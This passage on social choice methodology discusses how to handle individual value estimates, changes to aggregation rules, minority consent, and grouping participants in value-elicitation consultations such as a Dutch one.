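None of these verdicts justifies replacing the person's estimate with the aggregate. Even when the original estimate was wrong, the new one should come from the person's own answers, pooled with the population's in the usual way. Dropping an unsettled person can also shift the aggregate, as when removing inconsistent raters from the harmfulness data made the average rating stricter.

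Some findings call for changes to the method itself. Liscio and colleagues mention a longer list of values, a language model that handles a minority language better, and a more egalitarian aggregation rule. They say such changes should not be fully automatic and should involve the people they affect. The analyst should be most careful about changing the aggregation rule, because adjusting it after seeing who dissents lets the analyst choose the result. Liscio and colleagues also warn that people may misreport their values to gain influence. A rule that rewards distance from the group would encourage them to exaggerate.

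If Mara's difference is real, the next step is to find out how many people share it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how to derive a society's consent from the consent of individuals. Two of its principles are that an option should not receive society's consent at the disproportionate expense of a minority, and that it needs more than a few supporters. A minority whose difference is confirmed could therefore have grounds to block a rule that burdens its members heavily, even if it has too little support to impose its own.

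Separate agreements for different groups are another way to keep a minority's values visible, but they depend on sound individual estimates. For the Dutch consultation, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues grouped people by individual value systems taken from earlier research. If some of those estimates are wrong, people may end up in groups whose values they don't share. The analyst should settle the individual verdicts before forming the groups, and form the groups again whenever a verdict changes.
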